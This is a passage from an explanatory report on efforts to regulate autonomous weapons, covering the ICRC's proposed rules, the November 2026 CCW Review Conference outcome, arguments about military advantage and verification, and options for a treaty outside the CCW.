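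The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest part to interpret. The ICRC lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to violate it. The ban would affect few known systems if that means weapons that keep learning after launch, but if it means any weapon with a trained recognition model, nearly all modern searching munitions would be covered, including those that attack only tanks. Much of the ICRC's reasoning concerns software that changes during an attack, but the ICRC also objects to models that nobody can explain. States could agree on the wording and still disagree about whether thorough testing makes a model predictable enough.

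In a 2022 working paper, China accepted the idea of banning unacceptable autonomous weapons, but described them as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop and able to evolve by themselves. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up nothing by banning it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. A bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed a nonbinding five-year process. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the count includes states that were only open to negotiating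 one, so the headline slightly overstates the support.

After talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday, the parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, AFP via The New Indian Express, 2026). The expert group will develop it by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or something weaker.

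Thöni said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled for "elaborate". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) identifies Russia as the country that refused "negotiate". He reports that at about 2am the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone by 3.30. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings, but his account fits Russia's public statement in September that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions.

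The change of verb matters less than campaigners' disappointment suggests, because either version would have required consensus. Russia or the United States could have blocked a treaty in 2028 even after agreeing to negotiate one. Removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the new mandate doesn't commit anyone to two tiers of rules. Thöni nevertheless told AFP that the coming talks should work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate.

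Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The step is small, since it only changes the group's task from listing elements to writing an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

### Military advantage and existing law

AFP reports that countries that have the technology are reluctant to accept restrictions on it. Their concern is serious, because a state that gives up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it may lose soldiers, territory or a war. India told the September meeting that states live in different "security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technology.

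The ICRC's proposal would weaken armies less than this argument implies. The best evidence that autonomy helps armies comes from terminal guidance, which the treaty would not restrict, and missile defence, which it would mostly allow. Armies would lose most where jamming is heavy, because they could no longer send drones without a radio link to hunt for infantry or for ordinary supply lorries, which are not military by nature. An army short of soldiers might value those uses highly.

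Opponents also say that existing law is enough. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what the existing rules require of these weapons, so a treaty would give engineers and commanders clearer instructions. It adds that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better protection for civilians. That is a weak reply to Russia's claim about autonomy, because much of the devastation resulted from human decisions about what to bomb.

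The argument about clarity is stronger. A government that believes the law already forbids unpredictable weapons should lose little by saying so in a treaty. But this argument cannot justify the ban on targeting people or the complete exclusion of autonomous weapons from civilian areas. Opponents are right that those would be new rules, and the ICRC itself presents them as additions to existing law. Supporters have to argue that the danger to wounded or surrendering soldiers outweighs the loss of military advantage.

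### Checking compliance

Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos or test a factory for traces of nerve agent, but they can't reliably tell from a drone or its wreckage whether software chooses the targets. An army could also obey the treaty in peacetime and install the forbidden software when a war starts.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial remedy based on sealed records. A version of it could work like this:

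1. For every attack, the army stores the drone's video and the operator's commands in a file.
2. A computer calculates a short code from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
3. The army sends the code to a treaty body but keeps the file secret.
4. If a strike looks suspicious, the treaty body asks for the file and checks that it still produces the same code.

If an army carries out 1,000 drone attacks, 20 of which break the treaty, and inspectors open 100 files at random, each of the 20 has a 90 per cent chance of escaping inspection. The chance that inspectors open at least one of those 20 files is therefore 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This would be a powerful check on an army that recorded everything honestly, but an army that meant to cheat would make no files for the 20 attacks, and inspectors could detect the missing files only if they knew how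 many drones it had used. The system would also fail for small drones that lose their link and destroy their memory on impact.

Some arms treaties work without inspections, but others have been broken. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers and the 1972 convention on biological weapons both lack inspections. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. Autonomous drones are more tempting than blinding lasers, so the biological weapons convention is probably the better guide to how a determined government would behave. Even an unverified ban could stop companies from openly advertising and exporting weapons that hunt people, since they can't sell to many customers in secret.

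### Going around the veto

Parties to the CCW can start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the draft text. That leaves a margin of one, and some of the 66 may not want to defy the United States and Russia. Article 8 also says that states would adopt a protocol "in the same manner as" the convention, which gives opponents grounds to claim a veto when the protocol comes up for adoption.

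Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recommended in 2024. Their model is the campaign against landmines. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most governments thought the result too weak. In 1997 they concluded a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC would similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people but permit some that target equipment. According to the ICRC, the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the 1997 treaty.

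The landmine treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have recently left, citing the threat from Russia, which suggests that such a ban is weakest when a member fears invasion by a country that has not joined. Campaigners in the 1990s could also point to thousands of civilians maimed each year by a weapon that armies could mostly do without. Nobody has a comparable count of people killed by weapons that chose their own targets, and armies increasingly regard drones as essential.

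The ICRC prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states banned before armies had used them widely. It acknowledges that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons. Given Russia's V2U, it is probably too late to ban autonomous weapons in general before anyone fields them, but there may still be time to do so for those that specifically target people.

Even some supporters of a binding treaty oppose moving the talks. South Africa warned in September that separate forums would deepen divisions, and South Korea wants all the major powers in one process. A treaty without Russia would not protect a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian drone. It could better protect people in countries that joined, because their police and armies would have to give up weapons that select human targets.
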